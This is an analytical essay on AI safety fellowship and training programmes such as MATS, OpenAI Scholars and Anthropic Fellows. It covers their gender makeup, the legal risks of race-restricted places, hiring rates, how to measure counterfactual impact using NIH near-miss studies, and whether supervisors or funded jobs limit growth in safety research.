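AI safety used to be even more male than the rest of AI. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and roughly nine in ten were men. People chose whether to respond, so the true ratio may have been different. In the winter of 2023–24, there were about twelve men for each woman among MATS mentors and about four among the fellows they supervised.

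Among MATS applicants whose gender is recorded, the share of women rose over four cohorts from 24% to 31% in summer 2026, according to *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* in the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process. The trend is less steady than those two figures suggest, because women had already made up about 28% of applicants in summer 2024. For summer 2026, the analysis has the gender of only 1,373 of the 2,203 applicants.

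Men and women who applied met the mentors' standard at similar rates. Over the four cohorts, 77 of 989 women (7.8%) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) did so. In summer 2026 the rates were 7.0% for women and 8.3% for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To narrow the gender gap, MATS would therefore have to persuade more women to apply, since changing how it judges applications would make little difference. The analysis has too little data on race to show whether the same is true there.

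Women's share of these applicants matches their share of new PhDs in AI software and slightly exceeds their share of published AI researchers. If the newcomers stay, safety research should go from being more male than AI in general to about as male within some years. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the gender or ethnicity of its safety fellows, so their programmes may be more or less diverse than MATS.

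### How much 32 people can change

Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. If all 32 OpenAI Scholars had been women and had joined that group, women's share would have risen by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Raising it by one point would take about 3,100 additional women. The field was smaller when the programme ended in 2021, but even in a field a tenth of the size, women's share would have risen by about a tenth of a point.

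The scholars' weekly blog posts may well have led some readers to start studying, but nobody seems to have counted how many. The scholars could also have made a visible difference to OpenAI, which was still a small organisation. But the programme was several orders of magnitude too small to change who works in AI generally.

### Programmes that start earlier or reach more people

Google DeepMind has funded scholarships at universities, mainly for master's students from groups underrepresented in AI. The university teaches them, and DeepMind provides money and a mentor. A master's degree takes longer than Scholars did but gives the student a qualification that any employer recognises. UC San Diego's *DeepMind Fellows* introduces three students from 2020 and two from 2021. Some came from computer science, while others had degrees in economics, business or accounting. One planned to use the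 mentor's advice to decide whether to do a PhD. All five describe their hopes at the start, so their statements don't show how the scholarship worked out. Five students at one university is also no more than a Scholars class, and the scholarships reach more people only because DeepMind can repeat them at many universities.

Google's CS Research Mentorship Program pairs students from historically marginalised groups with Google mentors who help them get into computing research. Google's *CS Research Mentorship Program Class B Graduates* (2021) lists 201 people who finished in half an academic year, more than six times as many as OpenAI trained in all four classes of Scholars. Some attended historically Black universities such as Howard and Morgan State, or community colleges, where lab recruiters would rarely look. Each student got much less support than an OpenAI Scholar, who was paid to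 study for months. The programme also covers all of computer science, so many graduates will have gone into areas other than AI.

AI4ALL starts earlier still. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, launched this non-profit in 2017 to bring a wider range of young people into AI. Its summer courses introduced school pupils to the subject before they had chosen a degree, which is the right time to address the gap in bachelor's degrees. But a 16-year-old needs about a decade to become a researcher, and most will choose other careers. Deep Learning Indaba addresses geographic barriers. Since 2017 it has held a yearly week of teaching and research for Africa's machine-learning community, so that students can meet experts and each other without a US visa.

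The evidence on results is poor. Google's list shows that 201 people completed the programme, but not how many now do research or would have done so anyway. To find that out, an organiser would have to follow the participants for several years, along with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. A programme with hundreds of participants could do this fairly cheaply. OpenAI's eight participants a year would have been too few for such a comparison to show much.

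The national figures also give little evidence of the programmes' effect. All these programmes began or grew while women's share of AI researchers stayed the same. They may have prevented a fall, since the field was expanding quickly and companies were hiring from mostly male engineering departments. But a large effect on women's share should have shown up by now.

### From reserved places to a range of disciplines

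Meanwhile, the labs changed how they wrote about diversity. Scholars had been open only to underrepresented groups. For the Residency, OpenAI welcomed applications from everyone and promised to "make a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups in technology". It still wanted the programme to be as inclusive and diverse as possible, but a special effort to hear from people gives them no advantage once they have applied.

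Anthropic used somewhat weaker wording when it sought its first fellows in December 2024. It "particularly" encouraged applications from underrepresented groups in tech and wrote that safe AI requires a diversity of perspectives. OpenAI made a similar claim in 2018, though "perspectives" can also refer to academic backgrounds, such as physics and philosophy.

In April 2026, OpenAI invited people "from a range of backgrounds" to apply for its Safety Fellowship, giving computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction as examples. Its announcement does not mention underrepresented groups. The new wording keeps part of the old argument, since a social scientist may notice harms that an engineer would miss. But it drops the part about fairness, because a team with five different degrees can still consist entirely of people from well-off families who went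 to the same few universities.

### The law on race-restricted programmes

The law can't explain all of this, because OpenAI's reserved places ended with Scholars two years before the US Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions. The Court ruled in June 2023, in a case that a group founded by the activist Edward Blum had brought against Harvard.

The ruling was about universities, but lawsuits against companies soon followed. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that another of Blum's groups, the American Alliance for Equal Rights, sued the law firms Perkins Coie and Morrison & Foerster that August over paid fellowships for racial minorities and LGBT people. The Alliance sued under Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. Congress passed the act to protect people newly freed from slavery.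 The Alliance argued that a paid fellowship is a contract, so a firm breaks the law by refusing to consider white applicants.

According to Fortune (2024), Perkins Coie opened its fellowships to everyone, and Morrison & Foerster now looks for students with a demonstrated commitment to diversity. The drug company Pfizer had already dropped the racial criteria for its fellowship in February 2023, even though a judge had dismissed a suit against it.

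The case most relevant to Scholars concerned the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm that ran a contest awarding $20,000 and mentoring to each of four businesses owned by Black women. Two of three judges on a federal appeals court found that the contest probably violated Section 1981 and that the constitutional right to free speech probably did not protect it (Cooley, 2024). They ordered the fund to stop the contest while the case continued. *VC firm forced to close Black women's grant program after lawsuit* (Olson, 2024) reported that the fund closed it for good in September 2024. Lawyers had feared that the Supreme Court might otherwise use the case to end all race-based funding.

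The 2018 version of Scholars would be vulnerable to the same argument. It offered money and mentoring in return for a project and weekly blog posts, which looks at least as much like a contract as a grant does. Women of any race could qualify, and Section 1981 does not cover sex discrimination, but a Black man could apply because of his race when a white man with the same background could not. OpenAI might still win, since the ruling was preliminary and the court's decisions do not bind judges in California. Defendants have had some success elsewhere. *A long-running anti-DEI lawsuit could help companies defend themselves from reverse-racism claims* (MacLellan, 2025) describes a suit against the company Hello Alice over grants that may make such programmes easier to defend, though few companies will want to spend years in court over eight stipends.

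The federal government has also turned against affirmative action. On 21 January 2025, President Trump revoked the duty of federal contractors to take affirmative action on race and gender, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2025). The revocation did not in itself forbid anything, but the government has since taken action against institutions that consider race. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced a finding that Duke University's law school had discriminated in admissions, according to the 2026 edition of Gibson Dunn's update. The department relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to institutions with federal funding. That includes nearly every American university, so a lab can't avoid the legal risk by having a university award a race-restricted scholarship on its behalf. The American Bar Association also settled a suit over its scholarship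 for minority law students and widened eligibility, according to Higher Ed Dive.

OpenAI and Google changed their public language about diversity in this period. In February 2025, People of Color in Tech's *OpenAI Removes Diversity Commitment Page From Its Website* (2025) reported that the web address of OpenAI's diversity page now led to a page about "building dynamic teams", which mentioned people with different backgrounds but did not use the word "diversity". It was unclear when OpenAI had made the change. Google announced the same month that it would end its diversity hiring targets. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* reports that Google also removed "underrepresented groups" from its responsible AI team's web page. These changes don't prove that either lab hires differently, but they leave applicants and staff with fewer public commitments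 to hold the labs to.

A lab can still widen access without asking about race. It can advertise at universities it usually ignores, pay enough to live on and let people study part-time from home. It can also favour applicants who couldn't afford to retrain otherwise, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it asked how much difference a grant would make. These measures would reach many of the same people with much less legal risk, but they would do less for someone like Rhodes, who had a good job at Microsoft and still could not get into a residency.

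## Where participants go and how much the programme caused

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how many former trainees they later hired. The conversion rate is the share of participants whom the host lab later employs. The labs tend to give either a percentage or a number of people, seldom both. The table gives both where possible and includes MATS for comparison.

| Group | Outcome | Size of group | Share | People |
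|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fellows, autumn 2018 | Joined OpenAI | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| OpenAI Scholars and Fellows, over three years | Joined OpenAI | Not published | Perhaps 35–45% | More than 20 |
| OpenAI Residency, one early class | Got a full-time offer | Not published | About 50% | Unknown |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | Joined Anthropic | 10 to 15 planned | Over 40% | 5 to 7 |
| Anthropic Fellows, past cohorts | Joined Anthropic | At most about 200 | Over 35% | At most about 70 |
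| MATS extension, spring 2024 | Worked full-time on AI safety five months later | 36 | 61% | About 22 |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security | Not published | 80% | More than 200 |

### Hiring by OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI announced the Residency, it wrote that its mentorship programmes had brought in more than 20 full-time staff in three years, or one in six members of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of a little over 120. OpenAI did not say how many participants the recruits came from. Scholars had 32 graduates and the first two classes of Fellows had 12, so OpenAI would have hired about 45% of them. It also scheduled two more classes of Fellows for 2019, and if those had six members each, the rate falls to about 36%. Both percentages are guesses, because a few people went through both programmes and the earliest graduates may fall outside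 the three years.

The rate also varied between classes. All six Fellows from autumn 2018 joined OpenAI, and they made up more than a quarter of the 20 or so recruits.

Lazarus reported that nearly everyone who performs well in the Residency receives an offer, but the overall conversion rate depends on how many perform well. Brydon Eastman, an applied mathematician who came through the programme when residents still started in classes, gave a rough figure in OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), a recorded online event. He thought that about half of his class had "survived". In his view, the residents who got offers were those who quickly got something working, while some of the others, especially former academics, spent too long perfecting the mathematics of an idea before they had good results.

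Both statements can be true if about half of the residents in that class fell short. By mid-2025 every resident who received an offer had accepted it, so the share who get offers is also the conversion rate. With around 30 residents a year, a 50% rate would give OpenAI about 15 recruits annually. Eastman also said that each resident has a manager, who decides on the offer, and a mentor, who does not, so residents can ask the mentor basic questions without worrying about the effect on the decision.

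Anthropic wrote in its posting for the mid-2026 cohorts that over 40% of its first fellows had joined the company full-time. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, that would be five to seven people, and one hire more or fewer would have changed the figure by seven to ten percentage points.

Anthropic says in its current announcement that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went into full-time safety work at the company. 35% of the roughly 200 fellows to date would be 70 people. But the figure presumably excludes fellows who started a four-month placement in July 2026 and are still in the programme, so the number of recruits is probably well below 70.

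The fall from 40% to 35% does not show that the programme has become worse at finding recruits. Suppose the first cohort had 12 fellows and Anthropic hired five. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 15% to 72%, which includes 35%. Later fellows have also had less time to find a job.

Anthropic says it has supported "many more fellows" in moving to full-time safety work at other organisations, but it gives no number. That number would be more useful than the conversion rate to anyone who cares about the field as a whole, since a fellow who joins a government institute or a university group adds as much to the supply of safety researchers as one who joins Anthropic. Neither lab seems to have published how long its recruits stay.

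### The 32 Scholars

OpenAI named three former Scholars when it announced the Residency. Christine McLeavey, the pianist it had introduced in 2018 as Christine Payne, was managing its Multimodal team, which works on models that handle more than text. Christina Kim, from the 2021 class, was a software engineer on the Applied AI team. Jonathan Ward, who had been a Scholar and a Fellow, was due to return in 2022 as a researcher on the Alignment team.

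Kim was still at OpenAI in May 2024. She had contributed to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and worked in post-training, the stage where developers shape how a trained model behaves. Post-training includes some alignment methods and a good deal of ordinary product work, so it is hard to say whether her job counts as safety research.

Only Ward's job was clearly in safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published where the other 29 Scholars went, so the number who now work on safety could be anywhere from one (if Ward still does) to about thirty. The three named Scholars aren't a representative sample, because OpenAI chose them to advertise its next programme and would not have picked someone who had gone back to their old job. A researcher could look up the rest in perhaps a few days and find out whether they stayed in machine learning.

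### What MATS alumni do

MATS has published much more about its alumni. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, it wrote that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It said that more than 200 of them were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active.

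MATS doesn't explain there how it arrived at 80%, but its other numbers allow a rough check. It had trained a little over 450 people, presumably including the 98 in the programme that had just ended, so at most about 350 had finished before 2025. If MATS correctly counted 200 alumni at these organisations, at least about 57% of the earlier alumni had jobs in the field, not counting anyone who worked independently.

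A survey is a weaker source, because some people don't answer it. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, or about 27% of the 450. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, which reports the results, puts the share of respondents who work for an AI safety organisation at "50–80%+" across cohorts. Take 80%, which is 98 people. If none of the 327 who didn't reply work in safety, the share among all alumni is

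98 / 450 ≈ 22%

and if all of them do, it is

(98 + 327) / 450 ≈ 94%.

The survey alone can't narrow the range further. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end and is probably below 80%, since alumni with a good job in the field have more reason to reply than those who left it. According to the analysis, the survey attracts engaged and successful alumni and should be treated as an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

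The survey's breakdown of 106 of the replies by cohort also looks wrong. Its rows add up to 101 people at safety organisations and 86 at leading AI labs. It lists all 18 respondents from the latest extension phase as being at a leading lab, although they were still taking part in MATS or had barely finished. The answers were most likely miscoded, so the breakdown is not reliable evidence that 95% of alumni work in safety.

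The survey also asked what alumni had gained from MATS. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). (The text of the analysis ranks connections and the CV above skills, but its table shows skills first.) A stronger CV, connections and a reference help someone get a job whether or not they have become a better researcher.

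Follow-up of a single cohort is easier to interpret. MATS contacted participants in its 36-place spring 2024 extension about five months after the programme. It found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. A third were pursuing independent research, so some of those working on safety had no employer. Three quarters had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. These are good results, but MATS had selected these people twice, once for the main programme and again for the extension.

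### What would have happened anyway

A programme can have excellent alumni without having made much difference to them. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme. Suppose a programme has N participants. A share p₁ of them work in safety two years later, and a share p₀ would have been doing so anyway. The programme has then added

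N × (p₁ − p₀)

people to the field. With 100 fellows, 80 of whom end up in safety, the effect is 80 people if none of them would have got there alone, but only 20 if 60 of them would have.

On Anthropic's terms for mid-2026, the stipend and compute for four months come to about $127,000 per fellow, or $12.7 million for 100. That is around $160,000 for each fellow who ends up in safety, but $635,000 for each one who would not have done so without the programme. These figures slightly understate the programme's value, since fellows also produce research during the four months. The programme may also get people into the field sooner. If the 60 who would have entered anyway each start a year earlier, the field gains 60 years of work, which a count taken two years later would miss.

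Labs choose the people most likely to succeed without help. McLeavey had spent a year studying machine learning through online courses before she joined Scholars. Kim had worked on machine learning at a start-up and was studying on her own, and several of her flatmates were researchers at OpenAI. Eastman had used machine learning in his doctoral research on cancer and had followed OpenAI's work for years. Even if OpenAI had turned all three down, at least one of them would very likely have gone into AI anyway.

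Still, the programmes may have mattered to them. McLeavey called Scholars her "foot in the door" and said OpenAI's support gave her the confidence to switch full-time. Kim's flatmates had suggested that she build a start-up around language models, and without Scholars she might have done that instead of research.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants can greatly overstate a programme's effect. In a rough hypothetical example, 30% of all applicants to a safety fellowship would go into safety research without it. The programme accepts the top 5.7% by score, as MATS did in summer 2026, and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with how strongly applicants are headed for the field. If both follow a bell curve, about 70% of those accepted would have gone into safety anyway, compared with 28% of those rejected. Even if the programme had no effect, its fellows would therefore be about two and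 a half times as likely as rejected applicants to become safety researchers. If 80% of its fellows went into safety, its real effect would be ten percentage points, but a comparison with all rejected applicants would put it at 52.

A better comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out. In the calculation, about 62% of each group would go into safety without the programme, so if the groups differ later, the programme is the likely reason.

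Asking the participants is easier but less reliable. MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would otherwise have done that winter. Scholars could choose more than one answer, and the answers included independent research. These answers help check the assumption that people would have stayed in unrelated jobs. But a scholar who would have done independent research that winter might have given up by spring or found a job sooner, and the scholars can't really know which.

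### What near misses show in medicine

Economists have made this kind of comparison in medical research, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has trained thousands of people and kept at least some records of the applicants it rejected. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for NIH postdoctoral training grants from 1980 to 2000 in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*.

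One of their methods was regression discontinuity. Reviewers score the applications, and the NIH mostly funds those above a cutoff. An applicant just above the cutoff is hardly any better than one just below it. If later publications rise gradually with the score but jump at the cutoff, the jump measures the effect of the grant. NIH staff have some discretion over whom to fund, which blurs the cutoff and makes the method less precise.

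Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. The typical grant holder therefore published about six papers, but would have published about five without the grant. Someone who counted only grant holders' papers would credit the programme with all six, although it caused about one of them.

Money for young researchers does not always have even this effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares young medical scientists in Russia who won a government grant with unsuccessful applicants. The winners' publications and citations grew no more than those of the other applicants. Pooling the data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small effect, but the study attributes it to scientists who were already publishing a lot and would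 have kept improving anyway.

These grants went to people who were already scientists, whereas the labs' programmes are meant to change what people do for a living. The best evidence on that comes from an NIH research programme during the Vietnam War. At the height of the war, the US military drafted about two thirds of new doctors. A doctor could meet his obligation by doing research under NIH scientists for two or three years instead, so the programme attracted many men who had never planned to become researchers. Anthony Fauci, who took part and later directed NIH's institute for infectious diseases, thought that without the programme he would probably have been practising medicine in New York.

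*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and were interviewed at NIH. Of these, 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. The study was possible only because an archivist found the index cards of unsuccessful applicants in 2015, which people had believed were destroyed.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect of attending |
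|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | 15 to 21 percentage points |
| First job in academic medicine | 76% | 57% | 7 to 16 percentage points |
| Career publications (average) | 77.7 | 37.2 | 61% to 68% more after training |

The men who got in had stronger records to begin with, so Azoulay and colleagues could not simply subtract one column from the other. They first estimated each man's chance of attending, e, from such things as his medical school, his publications and whether he had a PhD. They then gave each man a weight in the comparison:

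- 1/e if he attended
- 1/(1 − e) if he did not

A man who had an 80% chance of attending but did not attend gets a weight of 5, because men like him are much rarer among non-attendees than among attendees. An attendee with the same record gets a weight of 1.25. With these weights, the two groups have similar records on average. Before weighting, attendees published 93% more papers after their training than non-attendees did. After weighting, the gap was 68%, or 61% when estimated only for the kind of men who attended. Differences in the two groups' records therefore explain roughly 30% of the original gap.

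Weighting can correct only for what was on record. If interviewers recognised promise that didn't show up in a man's file, the true effect is smaller. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that interviewers could do this. They cite a case from 1979, when the state legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students, all of whom it had interviewed and rejected. Those students did about as well as their classmates, both in their studies and with patients. Azoulay and colleagues also calculated that hidden qualities would have to influence selection more than everything on record to explain the whole effect. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though it could still explain part of the remaining gap.

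They had hoped to get a cleaner test from the lottery that the government used for some years to decide which men were liable for the draft. The lottery would have been close to a random experiment if men with unlucky numbers had been more likely to end up at NIH. But these men were no more likely to go there, perhaps because most had already deferred their service as students.

Much of the effect came from getting people into research. Among men who started their careers as researchers, the estimated effects were much smaller, in some cases by half. That fits the modest result for the postdocs, nearly all of whom would presumably have stayed in research for some years even without a grant. In the abstract of a revised version, Azoulay and colleagues add that the trainees later mentored more people who became successful researchers, so the benefits may have extended to another generation.

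The gains were at least as large for men who had published nothing when they applied, which weakens the case for admitting only people who already have a research record. A lab that selects this way will have more impressive alumni, but it may change fewer careers.

There are good reasons to expect less from a lab fellowship than from the NIH programme. A fellowship lasts four months rather than two or three years, and the men who stayed at NIH for a third year did better than those who left after two (though NIH may have kept the most promising ones). The draft also filled the NIH programme with people who would otherwise have gone into ordinary medical practice. Anthropic looks for applicants who already care about the risks of advanced AI, and many of them are probably trying to get into safety by several routes at once, so their p₀ is likely to be high. But it may be harder to enter safety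 research unaided than it was to enter medical research, because the field is young and has few established routes into it. We don't know how these differences balance out, and we can't find out from the medical studies.

### What a lab would have to publish

A lab could run much the same test on its own applicants without naming any of them. For each cohort, it would have to publish:

- how many people applied, how many it accepted, and how many reached the last stage and narrowly missed out
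- the scores or rankings of the last two groups at the time of the decision
- what both groups were doing on a fixed date, for example two years later, using a definition of safety work chosen in advance
- how many people in each group it could not trace

MATS already has most of the first two items. According to the analysis of its selection process, MATS placed about 63 applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026. Mentors had ranked these applicants and were willing to consider supervising them, which makes them a far better comparison group than the roughly 2,000 others who did not get in.

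Tracing them should not be difficult. Azoulay and colleagues used LinkedIn, CVs, medical licences and other public records to reconstruct careers that had begun up to half a century earlier, and they lost track of only 13 people. A lab would need to trace a few hundred people who applied in the last two or three years, most of whom have a public profile. Using public records would avoid the low response rate that makes the MATS survey so hard to interpret.

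The small size of the groups is more of a problem. A comparison of 126 people with offers and 63 on the waiting list would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Data from a single cohort could therefore show a very large effect, but probably not one of ten points. Combining four cohorts of that size would halve the margin. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows, so comparing them with as many narrowly rejected applicants would give a margin of about nine points.

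Some people would also appear in both groups. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the analysis of MATS's selection process, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Someone who missed out in 2025 and got in a year later could count as a near miss, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Azoulay and colleagues used only each man's last application, which avoids double counting but moves the most persistent people into the successful group, and they may do better anyway. The safest course is to publish the results both ways.

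Applicants who narrowly miss one programme may also join another. Comparing them with Anthropic's fellows would then measure how much better the fellowship is than the next best option. A lab needs this estimate when deciding whether to add places, but it understates the programmes' combined effect.

Drawing lots for the last few places would show more clearly how much the programme caused, because hidden differences between the finalists who won and lost the draw would even out over several cohorts.

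Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Anthropic chose its first fellows in early 2025, so it could now check where they and the runners-up work. With so few fellows, this would be little more than a trial run, but it would show whether Anthropic kept good enough records to repeat the comparison for later cohorts.

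## Whether more trainees mean more safety research

A fellowship can recruit people who would not otherwise have entered AI safety and still add little safety research. Its graduates need a senior researcher to supervise them and an employer who can pay them to work on safety rather than on making models more capable. If supervisors or funded safety jobs are scarce, another fellowship place may only add to the number of graduates waiting for them.

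### How large the field is

Nobody appears to have a reliable count of safety researchers for 2026. A September 2025 tally of known organisations found about 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is probably too low, because it misses many academics who work on safety without calling it that. The tally lists ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, while a researcher there counted about 18. If the technical field kept growing by 21% to 26% a year, it would have added 125 to 155 posts in the next year.

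The number of trainees is far larger. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some of these people go back to a degree or move to another fellowship instead of looking for a job. But even if the field were three times as large as the tally suggests and grew by a quarter in a year, it would add only 450 posts.

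Job advertisements are somewhat more encouraging. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, mentions more than 300 open AI safety roles on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. If a typical advertisement stays up for two months, the board lists about 1,800 roles a year. But some are in policy and operations, and people already in the field will take many of the research jobs. Graduates therefore probably outnumber the research jobs open to newcomers, perhaps several times over.

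### When another place adds a researcher

The best way to increase safety research depends on what is scarce, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 fellows finish in a year. Of these, 100 can run a project on their own, 500 could do useful work under supervision, and 400 leave for other fields. Employers have money for 300 new researchers, but only 50 senior people have time to supervise, and each can take on two juniors. The employers hire the 100 independent fellows and 100 of the juniors, leaving 100 posts empty because no one has time to supervise the other 400 juniors.

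The table shows how many more researchers the field would gain from each of three possible additions. In the middle column, employers in the example can pay for only 150 posts. In the last column, only 100 fellows finish, with the same mix of abilities.

| Addition | Too few supervisors | Too little money for posts | Too few trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fellowship places | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 supervisors | 20 | 0 | 0 |
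| 20 funded posts | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When supervisors are scarce, the 100 extra places add only ten researchers, the new fellows who need no supervision. On Anthropic's terms for mid-2026, those places would cost about $12.7 million, or $1.27 million for each researcher added, though all the fellows would also do some research during the programme. Ten supervisors would add 20 researchers, but the field would lose any research the supervisors gave up to do this.

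Better training could help more than extra places. If a longer programme taught 50 of the juniors to work independently, employers could hire 50 more people without adding supervisors.

The last column may describe the field as it was in 2022, when far fewer people were trying to enter it. MATS accepted a third of its applicants that summer and 4.3% three years later.

### What employers lack

The evidence from employers fits the first column best. At the end of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. He found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire. They therefore looked for recruits who needed little supervision and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. Some larger organisations could have supervised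 more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on staff numbers.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that managers wanted people who could take charge of a piece of work from the start. Most of these organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies.

MATS and BlueDot both run training programmes, so they have an interest in how people see the shortage. Zurek also warns that much of what is known comes from a few sources, MATS above all. Organisations that have money but no suitable candidates will complain of a shortage, while those without money aren't hiring and may never be interviewed about it, so lack of funding could be a bigger problem than these accounts suggest.

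Job advertisements provide a partial check. In the *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers 69 roles at eight safety organisations, explicitly senior titles far outnumber entry-level ones. Only 11 of the advertisements give a minimum number of years' experience, and the median of those minimums is four. An older analysis, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, is less discouraging. It also found few entry-level posts, but most of the jobs it covers were for people with one to nine years' experience, which includes people a year or two into their careers.

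MATS has plenty of volunteers to mentor its fellows, and accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 cohort. But advising a fellow for twelve weeks is a smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, and not every volunteer is a good mentor. Mentors could still become scarce as the programme grows. According to BlueDot Stories, a podcast, MATS has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and plans to grow tenfold again. At the summer 2026 ratio of about five mentors to six fellows, 1,750 fellows a year would need nearly 500 mentors, even if each took part in all three yearly cohorts.

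Some of the supervisors could come from outside research. Zurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, yet organisations find such managers particularly hard to hire. They also struggle to fill several jobs that research fellowships don't prepare people to do. Barnes's respondents named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that leadership posts most often call for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, while research skills matter little. Nearly half of the positions advertised at the labs required information security skills.

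New organisations would create more posts. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field has given too little recognition to the people who start them. He also argues that there are enough good ideas to employ more people, because many research agendas could absorb them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic likewise report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. But a new organisation usually needs an experienced leader, who may have been supervising juniors elsewhere. It also needs a grant, and Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety.

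### Training that feeds capabilities research

A trainee can also become an excellent researcher and make models more capable. Kidd (2023) calls this objection to safety training programmes a real and important concern in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It applies more strongly to OpenAI Scholars, who learned general deep learning and mostly worked on subjects other than safety. The same skills qualify people for a job market much larger than the one for safety research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that US employers have posted about 1.6 million AI development jobs since 2010, an average of around 100,000 a year.

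The size of that market also weakens the objection. A hundred trainees make almost no difference to the AI industry as a whole, but they would increase the 2025 tally of technical safety researchers by a sixth. The comparison is closer at the labs, if only about 2,000 people can advance large language models, as Lazarus reported. Suppose s trainees go into safety and c into that group. The programme then enlarges safety by a greater proportion if

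s / 600 > c / 2,000

which means that more than about 23% of the two groups together must choose safety. A fellowship that selects for interest in safety should manage that easily. A general residency might not. Both totals are rough, and someone who thinks that faster progress at the labs is very dangerous will want a much higher share than 23%.

Anthropic's programme has moved partway from the first kind towards the second. In the job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic still described the programme's purpose as accelerating safety research, and every area it listed came from the pilot. Anthropic ran a security programme at the same time.

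Two of the five tracks in the September notice from USC Viterbi are new technical ones, machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning. Work on systems and performance normally makes models faster or cheaper to train and run. That is capabilities research by most definitions, although it also makes safety experiments cheaper. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because developers use it both to make models follow people's intentions and to make them better at long tasks.

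USC's notice refers students to Anthropic's announcement. That page still describes the whole programme as safety research, and its list of research areas includes neither systems nor general reinforcement learning. It also doesn't give the number of places in each track. If the five tracks were the same size, two fifths of the fellows would be in the two new technical ones, but the real share could be much smaller. Fellows in those tracks may well care about safety, and some will move into it later.

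### Who chooses the questions

Even fellows who work on safety may leave gaps in the research, because their mentors propose the projects and the lab often hires the graduates. University groups and small evaluators can seldom match a lab's pay, and researchers who hope for a job at a lab may hesitate to criticise it. If labs hired enough of these researchers, too few people outside would have the skills to check the labs' claims about their own models.

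The labs do, however, have advantages in experienced mentors, large amounts of computing power and access to the models that need to be made safe. Teichman's interviewees distinguished safety research from the work of putting its results into a product. For example, an engineer who reduces harmful answers must avoid making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can learn that work only inside a lab, and the labs mostly give it to engineers they already employ. Some of the most useful safety work therefore has to happen inside the labs, whoever trains the researchers.

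There is also little sign that the labs have drawn most researchers away from universities. An automated count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences found 9 on safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three still to come. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, a category that includes the labs and MATS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so some may be only loosely related to safety. Still, most of the growth has come from people outside the fellowship system.

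The same count suggests that labs sometimes fund questions that academics neglect. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were on interpretability, but only nine were on AI control and five on model organisms. Anthropic includes both of the last two among its research areas for fellows. Conference papers are an incomplete measure because researchers publish much of this work as blog posts or reports, but a university student would probably still find few supervisors in either subject.

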